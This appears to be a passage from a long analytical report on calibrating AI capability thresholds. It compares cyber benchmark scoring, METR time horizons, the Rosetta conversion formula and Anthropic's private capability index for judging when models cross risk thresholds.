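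Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI use a model's average success rate on a single attempt. Others count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI uses 12 attempts for its hardest set of security puzzles and 16 for its simulated networks, and Anthropic uses eight for a test on financial software. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so the model's reported score is about 97%.

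| Attempts allowed | Reported score if each attempt has a 20% chance | Chance per attempt needed for a reported 80% | Change in the 80% cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 8 | 83% | 18% | −2.9/slope |
| 12 | 93% | 13% | −3.3/slope |
| 16 | 97% | 10% | −3.6/slope |

With the slope estimated above for the expert tier, allowing 16 attempts instead of one would lower the cut score by about 22 points, or a year and a half of progress. Epoch's fit can partly account for this, because it assigns a lower difficulty to a benchmark scored over 16 attempts. Reusing an "80%" cutoff from one benchmark on another is still unreliable without checking how each developer counts attempts.

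Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, so the figures in the table are upper limits. A model with an average success rate of 20% might have a one in five chance on every task, or it might always solve a fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, it still solves only 20% of tasks when given 16 attempts at each. Real models are somewhere in between. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

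The right number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker working on a copy of a program at home can try as often as they like, but one inside a company's network may set off an alarm at the first failure. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so failed attempts there have less serious consequences for an attacker than they would in a well-defended company.

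### Token budgets

A model can also do better if it is allowed to work longer. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and a range of models on 291 offensive security tasks. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

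Lyptus estimates that cyber time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget was equivalent to ten months of progress, with no change to the model. The same model could therefore be well below or well above a threshold depending on the budget the evaluator chooses. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3 Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity, although it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

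AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its four tiers of tasks, which keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. Increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance there by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

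Most attackers could afford these larger budgets. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cut score calibrated at 2.5 million tokens applies only to models working within that limit. For a threshold about criminal groups, it would make more sense to calibrate the tasks at the amount of money an attacker could plausibly spend.

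### Open models on the two scales

Comparing the gap between open-weight and closed models on each scale helps test whether the two scales agree. The gap also matters because nobody can withdraw an open model that passes a threshold or monitor its use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the general ECI since January. In October, Lee and Barry found a gap of six to seven months on the Cyber ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart.

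It would be easy to conclude that open models are weaker in cybersecurity than in general. But the two estimates are almost five months apart and involve different models. The first is also an average over several months, while the second depends on one model, GLM-5.3. Two government bodies measured the gap in July, both using GLM-5.2:

| Evaluator and date | General gap | Cyber gap |
|---|---|---|
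| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | |
| CAISI, July 2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | | 4 months on separate tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | | 6 to 7 months |

In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that the open model matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. On CAISI's scales, open models were therefore closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability. This is better evidence than Epoch's two figures because it compares both abilities in the same model on the same date.

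CAISI's method is also simpler than Epoch's because it gives every task the same slope. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model needs an ability score 241 points above any task's difficulty to succeed 80% of the time. CAISI fits its general and cyber scales separately, so a number on one has no fixed relation to the same number on the other.

The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. AISI's gap grows from four months to nearly seven when it tests models on whole networks instead of separate tasks, although it regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. Developers can also train models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. That would make the general gap look smaller than it is.

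Even on a single scale, measuring the gap in points and in months can give different results. Epoch put the gap between open and closed models on the general scale at eight points and at four months, but at the recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The two measures differ because a closed model may have matched today's open model only four months earlier, while the best closed models have since jumped ahead. Defenders need the figure in months to know how long they have to prepare. A developer checking whether an open model has reached a cut score needs only that model's ability, not the gap.

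### "Claudiness"

Model families can also differ in which tasks they are good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The combination that explained the most variation, about half, gave every benchmark a positive weight. It is roughly the general ability that the ECI measures.

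The second combination was much weaker. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern at once as "Claude". The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls the result borderline significant, and the analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, so it may be partly noise.

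If the pattern is real, it affects cyber thresholds, because hacking tasks mostly consist of long work on a computer. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, and the developer requires 80%, so the cut score is 174. Suppose also that one model family does as well on the test as models with three points more general ability, and another does only as well as models with three points less. The first family reaches 80% at a general ability of 171 and the second at 177. A general cut score of 174 would therefore miss a model from the first family at 172, which passes the test, and restrict a model from the second at 175, which fails it. On a cyber scale that captured the difference, both families would meet the requirement at 174.

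Which of two models scores higher depends on the test. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close on ExploitBench, at 38% and 41%, but scored 48% and 71% on CTF-Archive, a large set of security puzzles. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and behind it on CTF-Archive. A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would have applied to Mythos Preview alone, while a threshold of 60% on CTF-Archive would have applied to both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Averages can hide such differences between tests. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level on both of Epoch's scales, at 169 on the general scale and 171 on the cybersecurity scale.

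Epoch's researcher asked why one dimension explains so much. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills in parallel because customers want all of them. In the second case, the link between general and cyber ability lasts only as long as developers keep investing in both, and a company that trained a model specifically for hacking would break it.

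### Which scale suits a cyber threshold

The strongest argument for the general scale is that it has more data. A new model usually has scores on many general benchmarks soon after release, while a Cyber ECI score requires only two cyber benchmarks with results between 5% and 95%, so some cyber scores are based on very few tests. The Cyber ECI can also lag behind updates to the general index. General ability predicts performance on most individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and the ECI, although the lowest was 0.46, and comparing very weak with very strong models inflates such correlations.

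The specialised scale fits the threat better. It showed the jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, and it can include models with too few general results for an ECI score. A model specialised for security work might have an unremarkable general score and still be dangerous. It would be sensible to use a general score somewhat below the estimated cut score as an early warning, and to base decisions about safeguards on the cyber scale and the threshold test itself.

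Even a cyber scale combines several skills. Irregular points out that an attack usually needs a combination of skills, and that different combinations can lead to the same harm. A model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. An average can't show this, because strength in one skill can offset the lack of another that the attack requires. The Cyber ECI also includes a test of defensive work, so a model can raise its score by getting better at detecting attacks.

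The largest gap is in discovering unknown flaws. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark of this skill, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had published. In May 2026 the number was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

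FrontierCyber does test discovery, and Epoch could enter its four levels as separate benchmarks, as it did with AISI's tiers. But a challenge can become harder or easier from one month to the next as companies repair flaws and publish them, and Irregular compares models only if they took the same version of the test at the same time. A cut score for discovery would need to be recalibrated each time, with several older models taking the test alongside the new one.

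## METR's time horizon: autonomy thresholds in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task is by timing skilled people on it, whereas AISI and Irregular sort cyber tasks by how hard they expect them to be. METR expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. A threshold for autonomy, the ability to do long pieces of work without supervision, could then be "succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours". Ho and colleagues published a formula that converts such a threshold to the Rosetta scale. The formula is accurate only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI by a predictable amount, which is only partly true.

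### Timing people and testing models

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people timed on these tasks as professionals with about five years of relevant experience. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can, and a program scores the result.

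Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 public-era tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Typically about four people had attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

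log-odds of success = slope × (log₂(time horizon) − log₂(human time))

This is the same item response curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability. Each unit on the scale is a doubling of human time. The time horizon is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time, so a threshold of 50% success on 40-hour tasks has a cut score of 40 hours. METR also uses the curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

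Unlike the ECI, METR's scale fixes a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes people, so a new model's results can't change a task's difficulty or another model's position. A task can also have a difficulty before any model has solved it, which is useful for a threshold that no model has reached. The drawback is that a task that is slow for people but easy for AI still counts as hard.

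GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, a model's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A model with a 40-hour horizon can therefore probably complete some week-long tasks every time.

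The hours also refer to work by someone new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working.

### From hours to the Rosetta scale

METR doesn't test every model. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and as of its May 2026 update METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A formula that predicts time horizons from general benchmarks would provide estimates for untested models and put a threshold in hours on the same scale as the biology and cyber thresholds.

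Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a Rosetta ability and a METR horizon. They used a random 60% of them to fit a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked the line on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, meaning that ability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The fitted line is

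time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

METR's own figures for four models show how well it works. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the last three:

| Model | Rosetta ability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
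| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The agreement is good, but some of these models were probably among those used to fit the line.

To find a cut score, an evaluator turns the formula round:

cut score = (ln(minutes) + 4.58) / 3.69

Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, whose natural logarithm is 7.78. Adding 4.58 and dividing by 3.69 gives a cut score of 3.35. Each doubling of the required time adds 0.19 to the cut score, or about 4.5 ECI points.

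The cut score of 3.35 is well above the score of GPT-5, the strongest model in the Rosetta data, and 40 hours is 13 times the horizon that the formula predicts for GPT-5. If the true relation above GPT-5 were 10% steeper or shallower than the fitted line, the cut score would move by about two ECI points. This error is small, but the estimate assumes that the relation remains a straight line.

Newer models provide a rough test of the formula. A Rosetta ability of 3.35 corresponds to an ECI of about 167. GPT-6 Astra has two ECI scores, 166 and 169, for which the formula predicts horizons of 35 and 56 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, in METR's latest results, Astra finishes tasks that take humans about a work week. "About a work week" is vague, but the formula seems to have held up well over more than four doublings.

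A threshold stated in weeks or months needs a defined number of hours per week or month. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the frontier to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and gave the matching horizon as 17 weeks. Their formula gives roughly 1,900 hours at 4.4, which is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. Their figure is closer to the second, so they appear to have used 168-hour weeks. Switching between the two definitions moves a cut score by about nine ECI points.

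### Placing an 80% requirement

The formula predicts the horizon at 50% success. To place a threshold set at 80% success, an evaluator also needs to know how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo, and its 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long. If that ratio holds for longer tasks, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 220 hours.

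| Human time of the tasks | Cut score at 50% (ECI) | Cut score at 80% (ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.35 (143) | 2.81 (154) |
| 8 hours | 2.91 (156) | 3.37 (167) |
| 40 hours | 3.35 (167) | 3.81 (178) |
| 160 hours, a working month | 3.73 (176) | 4.19 (187) |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 4.41 (192) | 4.87 (203) |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds 11 ECI points to the cut score. A threshold of 80% on one-day tasks is therefore about as demanding as 50% on one-week tasks. The record ECI of 174 is above both of these cut scores but below the one for 80% on one-week tasks.

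The ratio varies between models because METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each one. For o3 it was 4.6 rather than 5.5. Grok 4 had a longer horizon than o3 at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. Only Grok 4 would have exceeded a threshold of 100 minutes at 50%, and only o3 would have exceeded a threshold of 20 minutes at 80%. No single ability value can therefore represent both thresholds for both models.

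METR has also tried a version with one slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method on 11 of 12 measures, so much of the apparent difference between models' slopes may be noise. With a common slope, every model has the same ratio, and an 80% requirement adds a fixed distance to the cut score.

The assumed shape of the curve also matters. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, also tries a model in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two approaches produce similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But under exponential decay, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and an 80% requirement adds only 0.31 to the cut score instead of 0.46, a difference of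 almost four ECI points.

METR declines to publish a time horizon at 99% success because the estimate would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change it. METR's data therefore can't provide a threshold for near-certain success on long tasks.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that can never fall, so difficulty could rise quickly over one range of task lengths and slowly over another. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty differ from the typical value for its length. They repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the 79 task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the missing results. Both versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

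The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose a developer sets one threshold at 5 minutes and another, with stricter safeguards, at 20 minutes. The Rosetta formula puts them nine ECI points apart, or about eight months at the recent pace. In the flat range, models would reach both at nearly the same ability, leaving the developer very little time between them. Small errors in a model's estimated ability would also produce large errors in its predicted horizon there.

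Today's leading models are far above that range. Predictions improve mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the three methods nearly agree. The flat range may still affect the 80% column of the table above, because GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies inside it. If difficulty rises more steeply at longer times, the ratio between the two horizons should be smaller than 5.5 there, and the true 80% cut scores should be somewhat lower.

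The finding also helps explain why the Rosetta formula works. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to time, then rescaled the abilities to match METR's published horizons. The rescaled abilities matched those horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons thus seem to behave like an ordinary ability score expressed in hours. Ho and colleagues' line links one ability scale to another, so it can work well even where the hours are wrong.

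The Rosetta formula gives a reasonable cut score for a threshold defined as "a METR horizon of 40 hours", but if the threshold is "half of the tasks that take people 40 hours", the evaluator also needs to know how difficult such tasks are for AI. The longest tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond the tested range. If there were another flat stretch above 30 hours, a model able to do week-long tasks could soon do month-long ones too.

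### Estimating difficulty from models first

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reverses METR's order by first estimating how hard each task is for models, then comparing that difficulty with human time. Its data combine 170 METR tasks with four other benchmarks, covering real software bugs, machine-learning competitions, office work and security puzzles. About half of the possible model-task pairs had results. When a model had attempted a METR task several times, *BRIDGE* counted the task as solved if at least half the attempts succeeded.

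They estimated a difficulty and slope for each task without using human times. They then fitted a straight line relating the METR tasks' difficulties to the logarithms of their human times. The R² was 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This can be consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's result, because METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours, and a strong relation across that range can easily contain a flat stretch.

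The line lets Liu and colleagues predict how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. They tested this on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions that recorded how long the first human team took. The predictions were within a factor of two of the actual time for 92.3% of the puzzles, though the R² was only 0.45. Both figures are possible if most of the puzzles took fairly similar times, which would make a factor of two a lenient test. Two language models' estimates, based on the task descriptions, put the puzzles in roughly the right order but were too high.

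A factor-of-two error moves a cut score by 4.5 ECI points, or about four months of progress, which is acceptable for an early warning. But Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench puzzle that no model had solved, because they could not reliably estimate its difficulty. Thresholds often concern such tasks. METR's method can place them on its scale as long as people can do them, while BRIDGE can place them only after some model succeeds.

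BRIDGE also shows that the hours are unnecessary once models have attempted the dangerous tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time are scattered around the line relating time to difficulty, so "a 40-hour task" covers a range of difficulties. An evaluator who has calibrated the dangerous tasks can apply the rule for examination pass marks to their difficulties and slopes, and keep the hours as a description for readers. Liu and colleagues found much steeper curves for METR's tasks and the software bugs than for the competitions and office work, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% raises the required ability more for the competitions and office work.

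*WeirdML Time Horizons* takes a cheaper approach, using language models to guess how long a median AI researcher would need for 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 37.7 hours in February 2026, which would almost have met a 40-hour threshold on this version of the scale. The language models' guesses were three to eight times higher than estimates the benchmark's author had made beforehand for three of the tasks. Correcting for this brought the horizons close to METR's.

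The same analysis found that tasks that take humans equally long can involve different kinds of work. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for reaching scores of 90% or 95% on a task than for reaching 25% or 50%. The author suggests that a high score may need one brilliant insight and little code, while a modest score on another task may need many hours of routine programming. Both could take a person a week, so they count as equally hard under a threshold in hours, even though AI has a large advantage on the second.

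### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's release note (2026). Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the Rosetta formula, that interval is 16 ECI points wide, more than a year of progress. It would have been impossible to tell whether the model had crossed a threshold set at either 8 or 40 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

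This interval leaves out error in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five ECI points. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the horizons are better for measuring the pace of progress than for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

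### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, presents them as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says the update adds open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

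Estimated times were already more common among the longest tasks in the older set, as Cotra notes, because hiring several professionals for weeks each is slow and expensive. Any error in an estimate is also an error in the task's difficulty rating. If evaluators believe a task takes 80 hours and it really takes 40, models that pass it will seem one doubling more able than they are. An error as large as the one found for WeirdML, a factor of three to eight, would amount to 7 to 14 ECI points. For the longest tasks, "hours of human work" is partly expert judgement, like Irregular's difficulty levels.

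According to Faisal, time horizons are still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. This rate is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is a pace of progress rather than a number of hours. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's separate study of the company.

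Because ability on METR's scale is the logarithm of the horizon, doubling the pace of progress would halve the horizon's doubling time. METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months, and later estimated it at about four months for the period since spring 2024. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the first estimate implies and 1.1 times as fast as the second implies, so whether the pace has doubled depends almost entirely on which period is used as the baseline. A threshold in hours avoids this problem because it needs no baseline.

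### Work that a program can't score

The update also included tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

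Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks are of this kind too, so training may raise the time horizon faster than it raises ability at other work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and each order of magnitude corresponds to 15 ECI points. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding video and one on a broad range of jobs, in which the time a task takes humans barely predicted whether AI would succeed at it. A threshold in hours therefore has no stable position on any ability scale for such work.

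*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Under the Rosetta formula, a threshold set at a given number of hours of company research would be about 23 ECI points higher than one set at the same number of benchmark hours. That difference is equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress.

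Naam's largest ratios are probably too high. For the best model on 1 September, Naam uses a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. With the Rosetta formula and GPT-5's ratio, a model would need an ECI of 175 to reach 26.7 hours, and none had an ECI that high by November. Astra's ECI of 169 gives about ten hours, still some 50 times OpenAI's estimate. Critics have also told Naam that some of OpenAI's internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible at every length, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon, as with a 70% threshold on ExploitGym. But the gap is too large for impossible tasks to explain easily, and METR's own research predicts a gap in this direction. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead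 of a program checking it.

An hours threshold therefore means different things for different dangers. Breaking into a computer network is a fairly good match for METR's tasks, because the attacker can check whether an exploit works. A 40-hour horizon on such tasks would be worrying even if the model had poor judgement about everything else. Replacing a company's researchers is a worse match, because researchers choose which questions to pursue and may not learn for months whether they chose well. A model could pass a 40-hour threshold on checkable tasks and still be unable to do this work, so it would probably reach the threshold before it posed this danger.

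Longer horizons are also hard to interpret. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. It asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or do the job with no help at all. METR writes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve working with a person.

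A developer could add a second requirement to an AI research threshold, such as a minimum share of model-designed evaluations that experts find useful. Evaluators can't yet turn that requirement into a cut score, because every model scores zero. The time a person needs for such tasks doesn't show how hard they are for models, because a person might judge an argument in minutes and models would still do worse. Until some models succeed, evaluators would have to run the test on each new model and report the result separately.

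## Anthropic's internal index: thresholds tested on private tasks

Anthropic used to test whether its models could automate AI research by giving them a private set of research tasks. A model that failed the tasks probably could not do much of the work of Anthropic's researchers. By April 2026, the tasks had become too easy to show that a model lacked this ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that recent models pass almost all of the tasks' thresholds.

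The results also depended on how Anthropic ran the tests. In one task, models had to make a low-level program run faster. Anthropic counted a 200-fold speedup as eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup as 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software for running the model, just below the eight-hour mark. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version of that software, far above the 40-hour mark.

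Anthropic now also tracks its models on an ability scale it calls the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The scale uses Epoch AI's method but relies mostly on private tests, so outsiders can't easily tell where a given AECI score lies on the public index.

### The Anthropic ECI

The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A model tested with and without step-by-step reasoning counts as two. Anthropic fits the public and internal results together, which puts the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. But only a few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of results. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, although the numbers fall in the same range.

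The error margins come from refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Mythos Preview's margin was wide because most of the benchmarks were below its level. Refitting shows how much a score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks go into the index, but not how it would change with benchmarks Anthropic doesn't have. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

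### A threshold on the pace of progress

Models can meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold by replacing its research staff or by doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July wording, the second condition is met if Anthropic expects the doubling, even if it has not observed it.

The second condition is a threshold on the slope of ability over time (unrelated to the slope of a task's curve). No single ability value can express it, and testing it requires dates as well as scores. Suppose the baseline pace is 15 points a year and the best model scored 160 on 1 January. If the next model scores 170 on 1 May, progress has been 30 points a year, double the baseline. If the same model arrives on 1 September, progress has been 15 points a year, equal to the baseline.

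To measure the change, Anthropic draws one straight line through its earlier leading models and another through its later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models was used as the break. If the break is at the model just before Mythos Preview, the later line has only two points. Dates also matter a great deal over such a short period, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, though the system card was not published until 7 April.

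The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 than it had over the previous two years, which is almost a doubling. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so a doubling need not mean that AI is doing the research. Anthropic guards against that particular misreading by using the fastest earlier pace as its baseline.

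Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model. Staff who had made the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement lags, because the pace leading up to Mythos Preview reflects help from older models, and that model's own contribution would appear only in its successors. A developer that waits for the index to show a doubling will therefore notice it about one generation late, which is a good reason to include expected progress in the threshold.

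Anthropic regards the index mainly as a way to show that the threshold has not been crossed. It argues that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. That holds only if the other sources of progress are as productive as before. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the overall pace stays the same.

### Linking a private scale to a public one

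Suppose a developer calibrates secret tasks on its own models and finds a cut score of 3.0 on the resulting private scale. To compare other companies' models with this threshold, an evaluator has to link the private scale to the public one and find the point that matches 3.0.

The relation between the scales has two unknowns, a unit and a shift:

public ability = unit × private ability + shift

If the two scales have no models or tasks in common, both unknowns can take any value, except that the unit must be positive. This is because a fitted scale can be freely shifted and stretched, as Ho and colleagues describe. The private 3.0 could be below GPT-5 or far above any existing model, and the results would fit equally well.

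Suppose one model has taken both sets of tests and scores 1.0 on the private scale and 150 on the ECI. These scores fix the shift between the scales only once we know how many ECI points equal one private unit, and they don't tell us that number. If one private unit equals 10 ECI points, the threshold is at 170 on the ECI, and if it equals 20, the threshold is at 190.

A second shared model fixes the unit. Say it scores 1.5 on the private scale and 157 on the ECI. Half a private unit is then worth 7 ECI points, and the threshold is four times as far from the first model as the second model is:

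150 + 4 × 7 = 178

The factor of four also multiplies any error in the 7.

| True ECI gap between the shared models | ECI points per private unit | Threshold on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 166 |
| 7 | 14 | 178 |
| 10 | 20 | 190 |

An error of three points in the gap moves the threshold by 12 points, or about ten months at the recent pace. Errors of this size are realistic, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was 6.4 points wide. If both shared models had intervals that wide and their errors were independent, the threshold's 90% interval would be about 32 points wide. Errors within one fit are partly shared between similar models, so the true interval might be narrower.

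More shared models help, but how far apart they are matters more. The next table assumes that each shared model's ECI has a standard error of one point and that its private score is exact.

| Shared models on the private scale | Standard error of the threshold at 3.0, in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Two, at 1.0 and 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Six, evenly spaced from 1.0 to 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Two, at 0 and 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Two, at 0 and 2.5 | 1.2 |
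| Six, evenly spaced from 0 to 2.5 | 0.9 |

Two models far apart in ability provide a better link than six close together. So an old, weak model can be very useful, as long as it passes some of the private tasks. If it fails them all, its ability can't be estimated from them, and it adds almost nothing.

Shared benchmarks can also link the scales. Each benchmark has both a difficulty and a slope, so one is enough in principle to fix both the shift and the unit, as WinoGrande does for the Rosetta scale. In practice, the estimated slope may be imprecise, and both evaluators have to run the benchmark the same way. Fitting all the data at once, as Anthropic does, still requires overlap. The fit will produce a single scale even if only two models connect the halves of the data, but the position of one half relative to the other will then be poorly determined.

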